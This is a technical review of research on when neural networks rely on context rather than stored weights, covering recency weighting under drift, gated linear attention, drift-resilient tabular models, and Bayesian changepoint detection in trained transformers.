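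The first two of these results indicate that context can be useful even when answers don't change, since every character kept the same label throughout. Burstiness and rarity, like a changing environment, create situations where the context contains the answer but the weights do not yet. The flies in the bitter-jelly experiment were in a similar position, because their inherited preference had not yet adapted to their environment, even though it was constant.

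Chan and colleagues also produced both kinds of learning in one model by making a character's frequency inversely proportional to its rank, so that the tenth most common character appears a tenth as often as the most common. Many natural languages have roughly this distribution. Models trained on this data stored the labels of common characters and could still learn new ones from context. Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, failed to learn in context on the same kind of data. LSTMs did better than transformers on the synthetic text of Xie and colleagues, so this failure must depend on the task.

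The second finding was that in-context learning can fade. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, repeated the most favourable Omniglot setting, in which every sequence was bursty, but trained for up to 50 million steps instead of the earlier work's 500,000. In-context learning rose to a peak and then disappeared as the model slowly came to rely on stored labels, even though copying from the prompt would still have solved every training sequence. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, kept falling and so did not reveal this change.

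More layers did not reliably prevent the decline in in-context learning. More characters slowed the decline, and so did a moderately skewed distribution, but an extreme skew kept in-context learning from appearing. A penalty on large weights seemed to eliminate the decline, which suggests that it is not inevitable.

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) explains some of this with a simple theoretical model, in which examples from rare classes first lead the network to rely on context. With enough data, the network sees even the rare classes often enough to store them, and in-context learning fades. Wurgaft and colleagues found a related shift in their urn experiments, where networks generalised first and memorised later.

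The fading also casts doubt on a conclusion by Ku and colleagues. They suggest that continuing to use context may carry almost no penalty for transformers, unlike learning in animals, because their Omniglot models still favoured context when labels were fixed and cues were perfect. (They also allow that storing the labels may have been too demanding.) But they treated 50,000 steps as the end point, and Singh and colleagues saw in-context learning disappear only in far longer runs. The tasks differ, so the step counts are not strictly comparable, but this bias towards context might well have faded with more training.

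### From small models to language models

All three studies use Omniglot and share an author, Stephanie Chan, so they are not independent confirmation. The people who wrote the text used to train language models also did not aim for a particular level of stability. Ku and colleagues describe their tasks as simplifications of that text and leave testing the principles in more complex settings to later work.

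Some information in text is stable across documents, and some changes from one document to the next. The capital of France is the same in almost every document and comes up often, so the weights can store it. The murderer's name in a new detective novel, or the value of a variable in a computer program, is usually consistent within a document but unpredictable from other documents, so only the context can supply it. In the small experiments, each task had a single level of stability. Text mixes all levels, so, based on the small-model results, a language model should rely on context for some things and on its weights for others. Chan and colleagues observe that large language models can do both, which fits the prediction but doesn't show that these properties of text are the cause.

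Training documents also differ in when they were written, and developers usually shuffle them, so an article from 2005 may follow one from 2020. A change of prime minister then shows up as disagreement between documents rather than as drift across training steps. The network can use dates and other names in a document as clues to who was prime minister at the time.

It is also hard to generalise from the fading result. When Singh and colleagues replaced the images with token embeddings from four LLaMA models (the vectors those models use to represent words), in-context learning again faded wherever it had emerged. But the task was still to assign fixed labels, which the weights could eventually store. By contrast, a network cannot store the murderer's name from a novel that hasn't been written yet. Fading is therefore more plausible where context and stored knowledge usually agree, and where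 longer training makes rare facts familiar.

Direct evidence about language models would have to track how their use of context changes during training. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) observes that researchers know much less about how models acquire in-context learning than about how trained models display it. Accuracy alone cannot show how a model uses context, because a model can reach the same correct answer by copying a similar example or by combining information from the whole prompt.

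If the small-model results carry over, the riskiest facts for a language model are those that nearly all its training documents agreed on and that changed after training ended. Training will have done little to teach the model to follow a prompt that contradicts them. Where documents disagreed, as they do about who holds the marathon record, the model had to learn to look for the current answer in the context.

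## Recency weighting when the environment drifts

When an environment drifts, premise 2 requires training to find a sensible rate of forgetting.

Suppose a pollster asks 2,500 people every day whether they support a certain party. Each poll has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is a noise variance of 1. True support follows a random walk whose daily steps have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, which is a drift variance of 0.01. Averaging several polls to estimate today's support reduces the noise, but support has drifted since the older polls were taken. The average of the last 10 polls has an expected squared error of 0.13, of which 0.10 comes from noise and 0.03 from drift. For the last 100 polls, the error is 0.34, and nearly all of it comes from drift. The best window is about 17 polls, with an error of 0.11.

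### The best weight for the newest observation

A window gives the seventeenth-newest poll the same influence as the newest and ignores the eighteenth. Exponential smoothing is more gradual. It keeps a running estimate m and moves it part of the way towards each new poll y:

new m = old m + K (y − old m).

The newest poll has weight K, the one before it K(1 − K), the one before that K(1 − K)², and so on. This is recency weighting with a constant discount factor of 1 − K per step.

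The best K depends on q, the drift variance divided by the noise variance. Let P be the expected squared error of the estimate after a poll, in units of the noise variance. By the next day, drift has raised this error to P + q. The new poll has an error of 1. The best way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each in inverse proportion to its squared error, so the new poll gets the weight

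K = (P + q) / (P + q + 1).

The combined estimate has an error of (P + q) / (P + q + 1), which is K again. Once the error has settled to the same value after every poll, P therefore equals K. Substituting K for P gives K² + qK − q = 0, and the positive solution is

K = (−q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2.

In the polling example q is 0.01, so K is 0.095 and a poll loses half its influence in about seven days. At q = 0.1, K is 0.27 and the half-life is just over two days. The first few polls should get larger weights because there is little earlier data. If the noise and the daily movements are normally distributed, no other predictor does better in the long run. The procedure is a simple case of the Kalman filter, the standard engineering method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy readings. The Bayesian mixture over all possible paths of support would make the same predictions, so a network trained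 on many such sequences has to match them to reach the lowest loss.

Gigerenzer's recency heuristic for flu is the special case K = 1. It is nearly optimal when drift far exceeds noise. At q = 10, for example, the optimal K is 0.92. Exponential smoothing includes the heuristic as one of its settings, which may help explain why smoothing could beat recency in the flu comparison Gigerenzer cites.

### The cost of a wrong rate

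For any constant weight k, right or wrong, the squared error settles at

[k² + q(1 − k)²] / [k(2 − k)],

again in units of the noise variance. The table applies this formula to three weights.

| Weight on the newest poll | No drift | q = 0.01 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.50 |
| 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 1 (recency heuristic) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tuning the recency weight to the wrong drift rate nearly doubles the error. The weight tuned to slow drift gives an error of 0.50 under fast drift, where 0.27 is attainable. The weight tuned to fast drift gives an error of 0.17 under slow drift, where 0.095 is attainable.

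A predictor can avoid this by estimating q from the data. The difference between two polls taken fifty days apart has a variance of 2 + 50q, which is 2.5 under slow drift and 7 under fast drift. If training sequences drift at different rates, the best predictor estimates both the current level and the drift rate from the context. Premise 2 therefore has a weaker version for drift, in which a network learns a single forgetting rate that suits its training data on average, and a stronger version, in which it learns to adjust the rate to each sequence.

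### A running sum that forgets

Not every architecture can forget in this way. In the attention layers of a transformer, every token supplies a key and a value, and the current token supplies a query, which determines how much each value contributes to the output. Linear attention is a cheaper variant that stores the past in a running sum S:

new S = old S + value × key, and output = S × query.

A single layer of linear attention cannot favour recent examples, whatever its weights, unless its inputs also encode position. It sums over the examples, and a sum is the same in any order. For example, if the layer is estimating w in y = wx, x can be the key and y the value. If x is always 1 and y has been 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, the products of x and y sum to 7, and dividing by five gives an estimate of 1.4 for w. (The same sum gives the first step of gradient descent from w = 0.) The estimate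 would also be 1.4 if y had fallen from 1.8 to 1.0. Without position, the layer therefore fails the realizability condition for matching the Bayesian mixture.

Gated linear attention multiplies the old sum by a forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, before adding the new product:

new S = λ × old S + value × key.

With λ = 0.5, the newest example has weight 1, the one before it 0.5, then 0.25, and so on. Dividing by the total weight gives an estimate of 1.63 for w, much closer to the latest value. The factor λ corresponds to 1 − K in exponential smoothing.

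### Regression with drifting weights

Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, compared the two kinds of attention on linear regression. Each prompt contains a series of examples with yᵢ = wᵢ · xᵢ, where the weights change from one example to the next by a first-order autoregressive process:

wᵢ = γwᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ.

Here eᵢ is a random disturbance. A value of γ below 1 pulls the weights back towards zero, and at γ = 1 the process is a random walk. At γ = 0.95, the current weights have a correlation of 0.60 with those from ten examples ago and 0.08 with those from fifty examples ago.

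Although the labels contain no measurement noise, the model needs more than the newest example, because the experiments use ten weights and one example gives only one equation for all ten. When a layer estimates one weight from its running sum, the contributions of the other nine act like noise. Averaging over more examples reduces this noise, so the trade-off is the same as with polls.

Qin and colleagues prove three theorems about a single layer with a given λ. The ungated layer is the case λ = 1.

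- **Convergence.** From a suitable starting point, gradient training on unlimited prompts reaches a global minimum of the loss. The proof covers training in the limit of very small steps.
- **Training error.** An exact formula gives the trained layer's error in terms of λ, γ, the length of the prompt and the variances.
- **Test error.** A similar formula covers prompts whose length, drift or inputs differ from those in training.

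The evidence that the best λ is below 1 comes from approximations and experiments, not from any of the theorems. The researchers find that the error is lowest near λ = γ when there are many input dimensions and either the disturbances are very small or the prompts are very long. At λ = γ, each example's influence fades at the same rate as its correlation with the current weights. They caution that the best λ need not equal γ in general.

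Their experiments use ten weights, 100 examples, an initial weight variance of 1 and a disturbance variance of 0.01. With these settings, γ = 0.95 and inputs of unit variance, the ungated layer's squared error works out to 0.98. Predicting zero every time would give 1.03, so the layer gains almost nothing from the prompt. The best forgetting factor, about 0.9, reduces the error to 0.67. A Kalman filter that knew the process would reduce it to 0.53 or lower.

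Qin and colleagues trained models on 10 million prompts and again found that the lowest error required a well-chosen λ, including on test prompts of 10, 50 and 100 examples. Models with more layers did better. The researchers suggest that stacked layers track changes at several timescales, but they have no theory for this yet.

They also report that the gated layer had lower errors than two classical tracking methods. Least mean squares adjusts its estimate slightly after each example, and recursive least squares refits a line to discounted data. Their respective errors were 0.264 and 0.256 at γ = 0.8, 1.007 and 0.888 at γ = 0.95, and 1.476 and 1.292 at γ = 0.975. However, the researchers tried many values of λ for the gated layer but kept each classical method's setting the same at every γ. Recursive least squares had a forgetting factor of 0.98, which halves an example's influence after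 34 steps. At γ = 0.95, an example's correlation with the current weights halves after about 14 steps. The comparison is therefore better evidence that a wrong forgetting rate increases error than that attention has an advantage over classical filters.

In the last experiments, which used language, Qin and colleagues replaced the attention in GPT-2 small (about 117 million parameters) with either linear or gated linear attention. They fine-tuned both versions to classify the sentiment of film reviews and to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with examples in the prompt. The gated version was more accurate on both tasks, which they attribute to its ability to adapt to nonstationary data. This explanation is doubtful, because what makes a review positive does not drift from one example to the next. The gate may instead have helped each layer concentrate on nearby words. With λ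 = 0.9 applied at every token, text from 50 tokens back would keep only 0.5% of its influence within a layer.

Although the paper describes gating as a "learnable recency bias", its analysis uses one global λ that the researchers set by hand. The original form of gated linear attention computes a separate gate for each token from the data, so it could in principle forget faster when the environment changes faster. The simplified version discounts old data at the same rate whether drift is slow or fast, so it cannot satisfy the stronger version of premise 2. Its success shows that an architecture that can forget has an advantage under drift, and that training can find the remaining weights once someone has chosen the forgetting rate. Ordinary transformers do not need an explicit gate, because they have information about position and can learn to give older tokens less weight. Researchers have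 fitted discount factors to pretrained language models to test whether they do.

### Training on tables whose causes shift

A more direct test of premise 2 is to put drift into the training data and let the network learn to handle it. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) does this for tables, such as hospital records with one row per patient. It builds on TabPFN, a transformer that learns in context from the labelled rows of a table and then classifies the unlabelled ones. TabPFN's developers trained it on millions of artificial tables, using the same kind of loop as in the coin example but replacing each coin with a random process that generates tables.

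These random processes are structural causal models, in which each variable depends on its causes and some noise. For example, a hospital patient's age might affect their blood pressure, and both might affect their chance of readmission. To make an artificial table, a program draws a random network of such links, picks some variables as columns and another as the label, and generates the rows.

Helli and colleagues changed the strength of a few links over time. For each table, a second random network takes the number of the time period as input and outputs the changes in strength. Several links can therefore change together, linearly or nonlinearly. In the hospital, a new discharge policy might gradually weaken the link between age and readmission. Depending on which links change, the shift can affect the mix of patients, the frequency of readmission or the relation between patients' characteristics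 and readmission.

Each row also includes its period number, which an encoding called Time2Vec turns into several numbers. One changes linearly with time, and the others follow sine waves whose frequencies and phases the network learns. This suits trends and cycles, but removing Time2Vec lowered accuracy on later periods only from 0.744 to 0.742.

The researchers trained the ordinary and drift-resilient versions on about 31 million artificial tables each. They tested both versions on 8 artificial and 10 real datasets, using earlier periods as context and later periods as the test. They gave the ordinary version its data in three ways.

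| Version and data | Accuracy on later periods |
|---|---|
| Ordinary TabPFN, time ignored | 0.645 |
| Ordinary TabPFN, latest period only | 0.670 |
| Ordinary TabPFN, time as a column | 0.688 |
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 0.744 |

Keeping only the latest period, a crude form of recency weighting, helped somewhat. Keeping all the data with their dates helped more, and training on drift helped most. The drift-trained version differs from ordinary TabPFN mainly in its training tables, so its gain is good evidence that a network can learn to handle drift from examples of drift. On held-out rows from the same periods as the context, where nothing had changed, it was only slightly less accurate than ordinary TabPFN with time as a column (0.879 against 0.885).

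However, most of the gain came from the artificial datasets, where accuracy rose from 0.665 for the strongest competing method to 0.754. On the real datasets, accuracy rose from 0.712 to 0.736. ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, rose there from 0.820 to 0.822, which is well within the margin of error. The model's stated probabilities became more reliable, with the average calibration error falling from 0.083 to 0.062.

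Discarding old data also had opposite effects on the two groups. When ordinary TabPFN received only the latest period, without dates, its F1 score (a measure that balances false alarms against missed cases) rose from 0.467 to 0.574 on the artificial datasets but fell from 0.668 to 0.637 on the real ones. Helli and colleagues note that the shifts in their artificial datasets were stronger on average. As with the polls, old data helped performance when drift was mild but hurt it when drift was strong.

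### Discounting the past and extrapolating a trend

Recency weighting reduces the influence of old data, but it does not project a trend. In the example where y rose from 1.0 to 1.8 in steps of 0.2, the next value should be 2.0 if the trend continues, but no weighted average of the past values can exceed 1.8. On a steady trend, exponential smoothing lags behind the current value by (1 − K)/K steps, which is 9.5 steps at K = 0.095 and 2.7 at K = 0.27. A random walk has no trend to miss, because its past movements carry no information about the next one.

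Extrapolation is riskier than discounting. The simplest extrapolation adds the latest change to the latest reading, giving a forecast of 2yₜ − yₜ₋₁. If the apparent change was only noise, this forecast's expected squared error is five times the noise variance, whereas the expected squared error from repeating the latest reading equals the noise variance.

Drift-Resilient TabPFN can extrapolate to periods later than those in its context. In one artificial dataset, clusters of points move from period to period. Given periods 0 to 3 as context, the model shifted the boundary between the classes for periods 4 to 6 and became less certain the further ahead it predicted. Ordinary TabPFN tended to keep its old boundary, although it was also given the period numbers. To predict period 9 well, the drift-resilient version needed only the first four periods, while the ordinary one needed data from much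 closer to period 9. On another artificial dataset, in which two crescents rotate over time, the drift-resilient version reached an accuracy of 0.98 one period ahead, compared with 0.968 for DRAIN and 0.965 for GI, two specialised methods.

These artificial shifts are regular enough to extrapolate. Helli and colleagues found real shifts much harder to extrapolate because they are more complex, which fits the smaller gains on real data. The model also benefits from accurate dates. Its overall performance on a separate set of datasets fell when the researchers blurred the boundaries between periods in training, merged periods or added noise to the period numbers.

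A trend may stop without warning, even when a model has exact dates. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful shifts, uses a dataset split at the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008, after which euro-zone interest rates and consumer confidence changed abruptly. A model that had learned a gradual trend from the earlier rows would have had little basis for predicting this break.

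### Later tests on tables that change over time

*Beyond IID* (2026), by a team that includes several TabPFN developers, compared 11 models on a much wider range of data. Some of its 142 datasets had training rows from earlier dates and test rows from later ones. Three of the models were newer pretrained networks like TabPFN, known as tabular foundation models, which learned from the training rows in context. The others were conventional models, such as decision trees and small neural networks, which the researchers fitted and tuned separately for each dataset.

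On the datasets split by time, the foundation models performed worse than tuned conventional models. But 57% of these datasets had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the rest, and the foundation models did badly on large tables in general. Once the researchers controlled for size, the split by time no longer had a significant effect. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, the foundation models were competitive.

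Prior Labs, which makes the current TabPFN, reports a similar pattern in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). Tuned neural networks still did best on the datasets split by time, while the new model matched the best competitors on those with up to 100,000 rows. Prior Labs had adjusted its artificial training tables to include more columns, more categories per column, and test rows from groups absent from the training rows, but none of these adjustments targets drift.

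Such rankings show that in-context learners handle change over time about as well as models fitted to each dataset, at least on tables of moderate size. But both kinds of model could still lose accuracy. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, measured such drops directly and reported that all nine models they studied did worse after a shift, though the shifts were in region, poverty level and label frequency rather than time.

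*Beyond IID* also did not include Drift-Resilient TabPFN, so it cannot show whether training on drift would help on its datasets. Choosing more carefully which rows go into the context is an alternative that needs no new training. *CRUMB* (2026) takes this approach and contrasts it with drift-resilient models, which build the expectation of change into pretraining. A head-to-head test on real tables with dated rows would show how much of the benefit requires a network trained on drift and how much a simple preference for recent rows can provide.

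## Detecting abrupt changes from context

Forgetting old data at a steady rate suits gradual drift. For premise 2 to hold for abrupt changes, training must find a procedure that infers from the data whether a change has happened and discards old data only if it has.

### A coin that someone may swap

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and someone may replace it, once, with a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. The hazard rate, here the probability of a swap just before any given toss, is 0.01. The predictor is initially certain that the old coin is in play, so the possible swap before the first toss makes the odds on the new coin 1 to 99. The toss lands tails, which is nine times as likely with the new coin, so the odds rise to 9 to 99, a probability of 0.08. The chance of a swap before the second toss raises this probability to 0.09. A second tail multiplies the odds by nine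 again, which gives a probability of 0.48, and a third tail raises it to 0.89.

The table compares this predictor with one that assumes a hazard rate of 0.1. The forecasts allow for a swap just before the next toss.

| Tails in a row | Swap probability, hazard 0.01 | Forecast of heads | Swap probability, hazard 0.1 | Forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
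| 3 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Both predictors receive the same tosses, so only the assumed hazard rate determines how fast each one reacts. Reacting faster also produces more false alarms. The old coin lands tails once in ten tosses, and after each of these tails the second predictor lowers its forecast to 0.46, although the true probability of heads is still 0.9.

Exponential smoothing cannot match the Bayesian predictor's forecasts. To fall from 0.9 to 0.18 after three tails, it would have to give each new toss a weight of 0.41, and then a single tail would lower its forecast to 0.53. The Bayesian predictor falls only to 0.83 after one tail because one tail is weak evidence of a swap, while three in a row are strong evidence.

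The hazard rate also limits how confident the predictor can become. With a hazard rate of 0.01, the probability of the old coin before any toss never exceeds 0.99, whether the last thirty tosses or the last thousand landed heads. A predictor that ruled out swaps and was unsure only which of the two coins it had would need a hundred tails in a row to cancel a hundred heads.

If the coins can also change back, the rule is much the same. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* writes it as a sum, in which the predictor adjusts its previous belief for the chance of a switch and adds the evidence from the new observation. *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal* points out that two simple rules are extreme cases. Weighing all observations equally is optimal only at a hazard rate of 0. Judging the current source by the last observation alone, a frugal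 heuristic much like Gigerenzer's rule for flu, is optimal only at 0.5. In the same paper's experiment, 77% of participants did better than equal weighting would have, and 88% did better than the last-observation rule.

### When the new coin is unknown

So far we have assumed that both coins are known. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, dropped this assumption and allowed any number of changes. Their method keeps a probability for every possible run length, the number of observations since the last changepoint. At each step, the current run ends with a probability equal to the hazard rate; otherwise it grows by one. For each run length, the method makes a forecast using only the data since that run began. It then averages the forecasts, weighted by the probability of each run length.

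Detection is slower when the new coin's bias is unknown. Take the earlier example of 70 heads in 100 tosses followed by 2 heads in 10. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the data are about 37 times as likely under a swap after toss 100 as under no swap. With a hazard rate of 0.01, the odds of a swap at that point are roughly 0.4 to 1, although possible swaps a few tosses earlier or later raise the overall odds of a swap.

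Adams and MacKay set the hazard rate by hand, to 1 in 250 for daily returns on the Dow Jones index (about one change per trading year) and to 1 in 1,000 for weekly counts of coal-mine disasters. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) treats the rate as a sensitivity setting, with higher values making the method flag possible changes sooner. A network trained to predict has no such setting, so it has to learn from its training sequences how often changes happen.

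### Networks trained on switching coins

The founding experiment is by Genewein and colleagues, who trained networks on sequences of 256 coin tosses, each cut into segments with a different coin. Nothing in the sequence marked where a segment began. The bias of each coin came from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1. The researchers used four sources, which differ only in when swaps happen:

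- **Regular.** All segments have the same length, so swaps come at the same places in every sequence.
- **Uniform.** Each segment's length is a random number from 1 to 256.
- **PTW.** With probability 1/2, the sequence splits at its midpoint. Each half then splits at its own midpoint with probability 1/2, and so on. Half of all sequences have no swap, and the average is four.
- **LIN.** The longer a coin has been in play, the less likely a swap becomes. Its probability is 1/2 after a segment's first toss, 1/20 after the tenth and 1/100 after the fiftieth.

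The last two sources are named after exact Bayesian predictors, which serve as the experiment's benchmarks. Both predictors build on the KT estimator, a simple rule for a single coin that forecasts heads with probability (heads + ½) / (tosses + 1). After three heads in three tosses, it forecasts 0.875. *Partition Tree Weighting* (Veness, White and colleagues, 2012) introduced PTW, which applies the KT estimator to many possible ways of cutting the sequence into segments and averages the results. LIN does the same for every possible way. Each predictor is optimal on the source named after it. A third predictor, the KT Oracle, is given the time of each swap as it happens and resets its counts, so its regret shows what perfect detection would achieve.

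Genewein and colleagues trained transformers, LSTMs, simpler recurrent networks, and versions of the recurrent networks with a stack as extra memory. They trained each type from ten random starting points and measured its average regret on 10,000 new sequences. On the PTW source, the best run of every type came close to the optimum, except that the simple recurrent network did slightly worse. The median runs were less uniform. On the LIN source, every run of every type matched the exact predictor almost perfectly.

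On the regular source, the networks learned the schedule of swaps and did as well as the KT Oracle, without any signal that a swap had happened. On the uniform source, for which the researchers had no exact predictor, the networks did better than LIN.

These results support premise 2, because one training procedure produced a different way of forgetting for each source. Under the PTW rule, a swap after toss 64 can happen only if the sequence also splits at its midpoint, so evidence of the earlier swap should make a predictor expect another after toss 128. Neither a fixed hazard rate nor a rule that only discounts old tosses can express this dependence. A network that comes close to PTW's regret has probably learned at least part of this structure.

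### Other switching patterns and longer sequences

Genewein and colleagues then tested networks on switching patterns that differed from their training. Networks trained on the LIN source performed about as well on uniform segments as the exact LIN predictor. Networks trained on the PTW source were slightly more robust than the exact PTW predictor, and those that had imitated it best in training seemed to be the least robust. So the better a network learns one pattern of change, the more it may share the weaknesses of the Bayesian predictor for that pattern.

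This is a modest change, since the coins came from the same distribution and only the timing of the swaps differed. The networks kept adapting, but the Bayesian predictor's optimality no longer applied to them. On uniform segments, for example, a swap is as likely to come soon after the midpoint as at the midpoint, but PTW training teaches a network to expect it exactly there.

The researchers also tested networks trained on sequences of 256 tosses on sequences of up to 4,096. For all types of network, regret rose further above PTW's as the sequences grew longer. LSTMs, with or without a stack, held up best. Performance remained reasonably good overall, so the networks had learned a procedure that still worked beyond the training length.

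Part of the decline comes from the PTW source, because its likely swap times depend on the length of the sequence. In a sequence of 256 tosses the most likely time is after toss 128, but in a sequence of 512 it is after toss 256. On one 512-toss sequence with no swaps, an LSTM's main losses occurred around tosses 128 and 384, apparently because it predicted swaps there. When a swap happened after toss 256, the networks gave it too low a probability. Their training sequences ended at that point, so they never included a swap there.

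On a 512-toss example, the transformer's forecasts also got worse from toss 256 onward, while the recurrent networks' stayed stable. The researchers had chosen the transformer's position encoding because it worked best at the training length, but that did not guarantee it would work at longer ones.

### How a transformer could average over changepoints

Genewein and colleagues measured how well networks predict, which leaves open how a transformer might carry out the inference. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit construction for linear regression. The context is a series of pairs (x, y). Up to an unknown changepoint, y equals w₁ · x plus noise, and afterwards w₂ · x plus noise. The predictor knows neither set of weights.

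Let k be a candidate for the last pair before the change. The Bayesian forecast is an average over candidates,

ŷ = Σ αₖ mₖ,

where mₖ is the ridge regression forecast from the pairs after k, and αₖ is the probability of candidate k given the data. This is the same idea as the mixture over coins, with changepoints in place of coins. When the two sets of weights differ a lot compared with the noise, αₖ soon concentrates on the true changepoint, and the formula in effect discards all the older pairs.

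The construction uses four layers and relies on attention heads, which are parts of an attention layer. Each head computes its own weighted average of information from earlier positions.

1. **Running totals.** In the first layer, one head averages the products of x and y (and a few similar quantities) over all the pairs so far. The network then multiplies the average by the number of pairs to get a total. It needs information about position to do this.
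2. **Totals since each candidate.** In the second layer, a separate head for each candidate k looks up the running total at k. Subtracting it from the latest total leaves the total for the pairs after k.
3. **Forecasts and probabilities.** The last two layers use these totals to compute mₖ and αₖ for each candidate and add up the weighted forecasts. They need no further attention to earlier pairs.

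For example, suppose x is always 1 and the labels are 2, 2, 2, −1 and −1. The running totals are 2, 4, 6, 5 and 4. If the change came after the third pair, the labels since then total 4 − 6 = −2 over two pairs, and their average of −1 matches both. If the change came after the second pair, the labels since then total 4 − 4 = 0 over three pairs, and their average of 0 matches none of them.

The number of heads grows with the number of candidates because each head returns a single average. If the change can come after any pair from 10 to 20, the construction needs eleven heads to look up eleven totals, plus one for the latest total. If nothing is known about the timing, every earlier pair is a candidate. If the changepoint is known, one head is enough and the probabilities αₖ are unnecessary. Dudley and colleagues prove only that this many heads suffice. A transformer might need fewer, perhaps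 by ignoring unlikely candidates or by looking up one total to represent several neighbouring ones.

The proof also contains a slip. Its formula for αₖ scores each candidate only on the pairs after k, but the earlier pairs matter too, because different candidates assign different pairs to the old rule. In the example, a change after the fourth pair would require the old rule to explain a label of −1 as well as three labels of 2. The repair looks easy, since the second layer has already retrieved the totals for the earlier pairs. The formula also needs an extra term for the possibility that the change has not happened yet.

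### Hedging before a change and errors after it

Dudley and colleagues then trained transformers on sequences of 30 pairs, with the changepoint anywhere from 10 to 20. In the test it was always 12, so that a model could not succeed by guessing the midpoint of the range. They gave the models four levels of information: none, the range of possible changepoints, the exact changepoint in advance, or the exact changepoint only after it had passed. They averaged the squared error at each step over 5,000 test sequences.

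Before the change, the model that was given the changepoint in advance had the lowest error because it did not need to hedge. Suppose an ideal predictor is given only the range and has ruled out changes after pairs 10 and 11. Nine possibilities remain, so the chance that pair 13 already follows the new rule is 1/9. If the old rule gives a forecast of 9 and the new rule is equally likely to give positive or negative values, the best forecast is 8. Ignoring noise and the spread of the new values, this forecast has a squared error of 1 if the old rule still holds and 64 if it does not, for an average of 8. A forecast of 9 has errors of 0 and 81, for an average of 9. Hedging therefore lowers the expected error, but it increases the actual error while the old rule still holds.

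The same forecast is badly wrong just after the change, since 8 is still close to what the old rule predicts. The informed model stops using the old rule at pair 13 and forecasts as if it had no data, because it has not yet received a pair from the new rule. Dudley and colleagues report that the other models' errors jumped to almost ten times the baseline level, which is more than this reasoning explains. If the two sets of weights are independent draws from the same distribution, following the old rule should give about twice the squared error of forecasting zero. The size of the jump may therefore reflect details of the test.

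One step later, the model told of the change afterwards matched the fully informed one. The two models that weren't given the exact changepoint needed several more pairs. They behaved almost identically, because the supposedly uninformed model had learned the range from training with changepoints between pairs 10 and 20. All the test changes fell within that range, so they didn't show what a model does without that knowledge, as a change at pair 5 or 25 would have.

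The trained models came close to the best possible predictors for the information they were given. The model given the date of the change closely matched ridge regression on the correct segment, and the model given the range closely matched the average over candidate changepoints. The results were similar for sequences of 40 states from a linear dynamical system, in which each state depends on the one before.

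In another test, the new weights were approximately the old weights with their signs reversed. Discarding the old data would be a mistake here, because negating a good estimate of the old weights gives a good estimate of the new ones. The model given the date closely matched an ideal predictor that uses this relationship. What a model learns to do with old data therefore depends on how the environments are related, and discarding the data is right only when they are unrelated.

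### Tests where the model knows the date

Dudley and colleagues also tested TabPFN, the pretrained transformer for tables, on real data. They collected infectious disease records from Thailand covering 1980 to 2021 and cut out windows of 30 time steps around changes in government policy. The model forecast three steps ahead in one window, with the other windows as examples in its context. In some versions, an extra column gave each row's distance from the policy change. This column reduced the average absolute error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change.

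The gain comes from anticipation rather than detection, because the researchers gave the model the date of the change. When a forecast is made two steps before a new policy and extends past it, a model without the date will continue the old trend. Even the version without the date received a column giving the expected direction of the change. After the policy took effect, the advantage of knowing the date shrank as new observations accumulated.

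The other test on real data used the announcements of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates at the US Federal Reserve. TabPFN forecast the next day's value of the federal funds rate and of the S&P 500 stock index from recent values and, in some versions, the number of business days to or from the nearest announcement. Versions given this number had lower average errors for both series. Dudley and colleagues describe this as volatility forecasting, but the target was the next day's level. The reported comparison is among versions of the same model, so it does not show whether any of them outperformed the recency heuristic of repeating today's value, which is hard to beat for a stock index one day ahead.

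Both tests suggest that when people know in advance that a policy will change, they can put the date in the context without changing the model's weights. The tests do not support premise 2 for unannounced changes, such as the 2009 swine flu outbreak.

### Whether training finds suitable weights

The construction by Dudley and colleagues shows that suitable weights exist (the realizability condition) but, as they acknowledge, not that gradient descent finds them. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies a gambler choosing among slot machines whose payouts change, has a similar limit. It proves that a transformer can discard outdated results, restart its learning, and achieve the best possible growth rate of regret. When the total size of the changes is bounded, regret after T rounds grows in proportion to T^(2/3), so eight times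 as many rounds bring four times as much regret.

Evidence that training finds suitable weights has to come from trained networks. Genewein and colleagues' ten runs per architecture provide some, as do the regression models, although these models may be using an approximation that needs less computation than the four-layer construction.

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained a small transformer on sequences from five-state hidden Markov models, where the state can switch at every step. Each sequence came from a new hidden Markov model, and the sequence's opening tokens gave that model's switching and symbol probabilities. They compared the uncertainty of the transformer's forecasts, measured in bits, with that of the exact Bayesian calculation. Over the training length of 20 steps, the average gap was 0.000075 bits. It was 0.0125 bits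 at 30 steps and 0.029 bits at 50 steps, with no sudden jump where the training length ended.

Success depended on details of the network, however. A second transformer of about the same size, which Agarwal and colleagues used to compare architectures, had a gap of 0.049 bits, about 650 times the first one's. When they switched off attention in the top two layers, a network still did well at the training length of 20 steps (0.0016 bits) but failed at 50 (1.79 bits).

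LSTMs failed on this task even at the training length, with a gap of 0.41 bits, about the same as that of a network with no mechanism for handling sequences. Yet they were among the best networks on the switching coins, possibly because each coin source had a fixed pattern of swaps, which training could build into the weights. In the hidden Markov task, the network had to read new switching probabilities at the start of each sequence and apply them at every later step.

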